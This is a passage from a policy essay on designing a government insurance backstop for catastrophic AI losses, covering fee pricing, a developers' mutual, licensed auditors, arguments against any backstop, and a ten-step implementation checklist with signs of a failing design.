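Trout's survey would estimate the odds by paying experts for honest answers, but those answers could all be wrong. If their estimates of the annual chance of a full $100 billion loss ranged from 0.1 percent to 3 percent, the expected annual cost of the state's $60 billion layer would range from $60 million to $1.8 billion. As another source of information, Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

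The Foundation for Defense of Democracies would avoid the problem by charging nothing until after a payout, at least in a program's first years. That is reasonable for cyber losses, because the surcharge would fall on a large insurance market that is likely to survive, but AI developers may not survive to pay one. A government could start with a fee in the middle of the experts' range, publish the reasons for it, and change it every year. The first fee would certainly be wrong, but a fee of zero is the one most certain to be too low.

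### Would developers take less care?

Trout argues that governments can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so developers already have a free, unwritten guarantee. A written one with fees and conditions might make them more careful. This is a good reason for a government to plan ahead. But a government can rescue the victims of a catastrophe and let the developer go bankrupt, so the argument supports an explicit promise to victims far better than one to developers.

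The mutual is the part of the tower most likely to improve safety, since its members pay for one another's failures. Trout favors requiring developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialized insurer or mutual, and would bar them from using their own captive insurers. The nuclear industry offers an encouraging precedent. According to Trout, its self-regulatory body once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by sending ignored safety warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator.

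AI developers may not police one another as well as American utilities did. The utilities mostly sold power in separate territories, while AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods from each other, so they might resist inspections. A public regulator should approve the mutual's rules and let any developer that meets them join.

Prices also have to reflect safety. Trout criticizes the American nuclear fees because the government multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so operators couldn't lower the fee by running the plant more safely. An AI fee that depended only on computing power would have the same flaw. Outside auditors could supply the missing safety information, and CSIS wants governments to license them. Fathom, which developed the licensing model, paid for the CSIS paper. Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the bond plan, objects that developers who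 choose and pay their own auditors will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS replies that a public license and conflict-of-interest rules would prevent this. Those rules would help, but having the mutual or the government assign the auditors would be safer.

The state should also leave directors' personal liability insurance out of the backstop. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny directors this cover over a safety problem reported inside the company. Executives who might have to pay personally have a strong reason to deal with such reports.

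### The case for no backstop

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber. If it does, a government could make developers liable for the harm they cause, require them to carry insurance, and leave private companies to provide it.

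A harsher version of the argument is that an activity may be too dangerous to continue at its present scale if no insurer or investor will cover it at any price its developer can pay. Reti and Weil similarly argue that if their bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. With public cover in place, developers and regulators would not see that warning.

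These arguments are strong for a $10 billion loss, which insurers and a rich developer could pay. At $1 trillion, the state would pay almost everything either way, through a backstop or emergency relief, so the choice matters less. The dispute is mainly about losses around $100 billion, because insurers might exclude AI from ordinary policies after paying for one such loss. Hospitals and factories that didn't create the risk would then lose their cover. Refusing to insure those victims is a poor way to restrain AI developers, whom a government can regulate directly.

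CSIS suggests preparing a backstop while insurers gather data, and argues that if the optimists are right it would "never trigger and thus would cost nothing". That is too generous, because a guarantee can displace private reinsurance and make developers less careful even if it never pays a claim. Drafting a law in advance is still cheaper than improvising after a catastrophe, provided the law sets a high bar for opening the scheme and imposes a fee from the first day.

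### A checklist in order

1. **Gather evidence.** Require insurers to report AI exclusions, refused requests for cover and the terms of their reinsurance. Run a yearly loss exercise. Stop here if private cover is growing and buyers can find it.
2. **Name the beneficiaries.** Reinsure victims' property, business interruption and cyber policies. Create a separate fund for deaths and injuries. Keep developers' liability out.
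3. **Write the trigger.** Combine a loss threshold with a quick finding by an independent panel, and test the wording on past incidents. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over a $1.4 billion claim from the 2017 NotPetya attack until January 2024, because they disagreed about whether a war exclusion applied.
4. **Set the insurers' share.** Base it on their surplus, since AI premiums are too small, and limit what each can lose.
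5. **Create the mutual.** Require every large developer to join before it releases another frontier model. Set the collateral, the audits and the payment owed by a member that leaves.
6. **Set the state's fee and cap.** Publish the assumed odds. Decide which victims come first if the money runs short.
7. **Write the repayment rule.** Give the state its own claim against the responsible developer. For the remaining debt, fix a maximum yearly charge on the industry and a final date.
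8. **Rehearse a claim.** Insurers, the panel and the Treasury should work through an invented catastrophe and measure how long the first payment takes.
9. **Open the scheme.** Start insurers' duty to cover AI losses on the same day.
10. **Schedule the state's retreat.** Raise private shares each year, review the terms when capabilities change, and let the law expire unless legislators renew it.

### Signs of a failing design

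- Two developers with very different audit results pay nearly the same fee.
- The mutual has collected little money or collateral after three years, but the state still counts its full $30 billion as private cover.
- Developers move risky work into small subsidiaries that have few assets and fall below the size at which they must join.
- In rehearsals, insurers can't say which of their customers depend on the same model.
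- The panel needs a developer's permission to see the records that would show whether its model was involved.

- The state's fee stays the same through several generations of more capable models.
- Legislators cancel the first scheduled rise in private shares, although no large loss has occurred.
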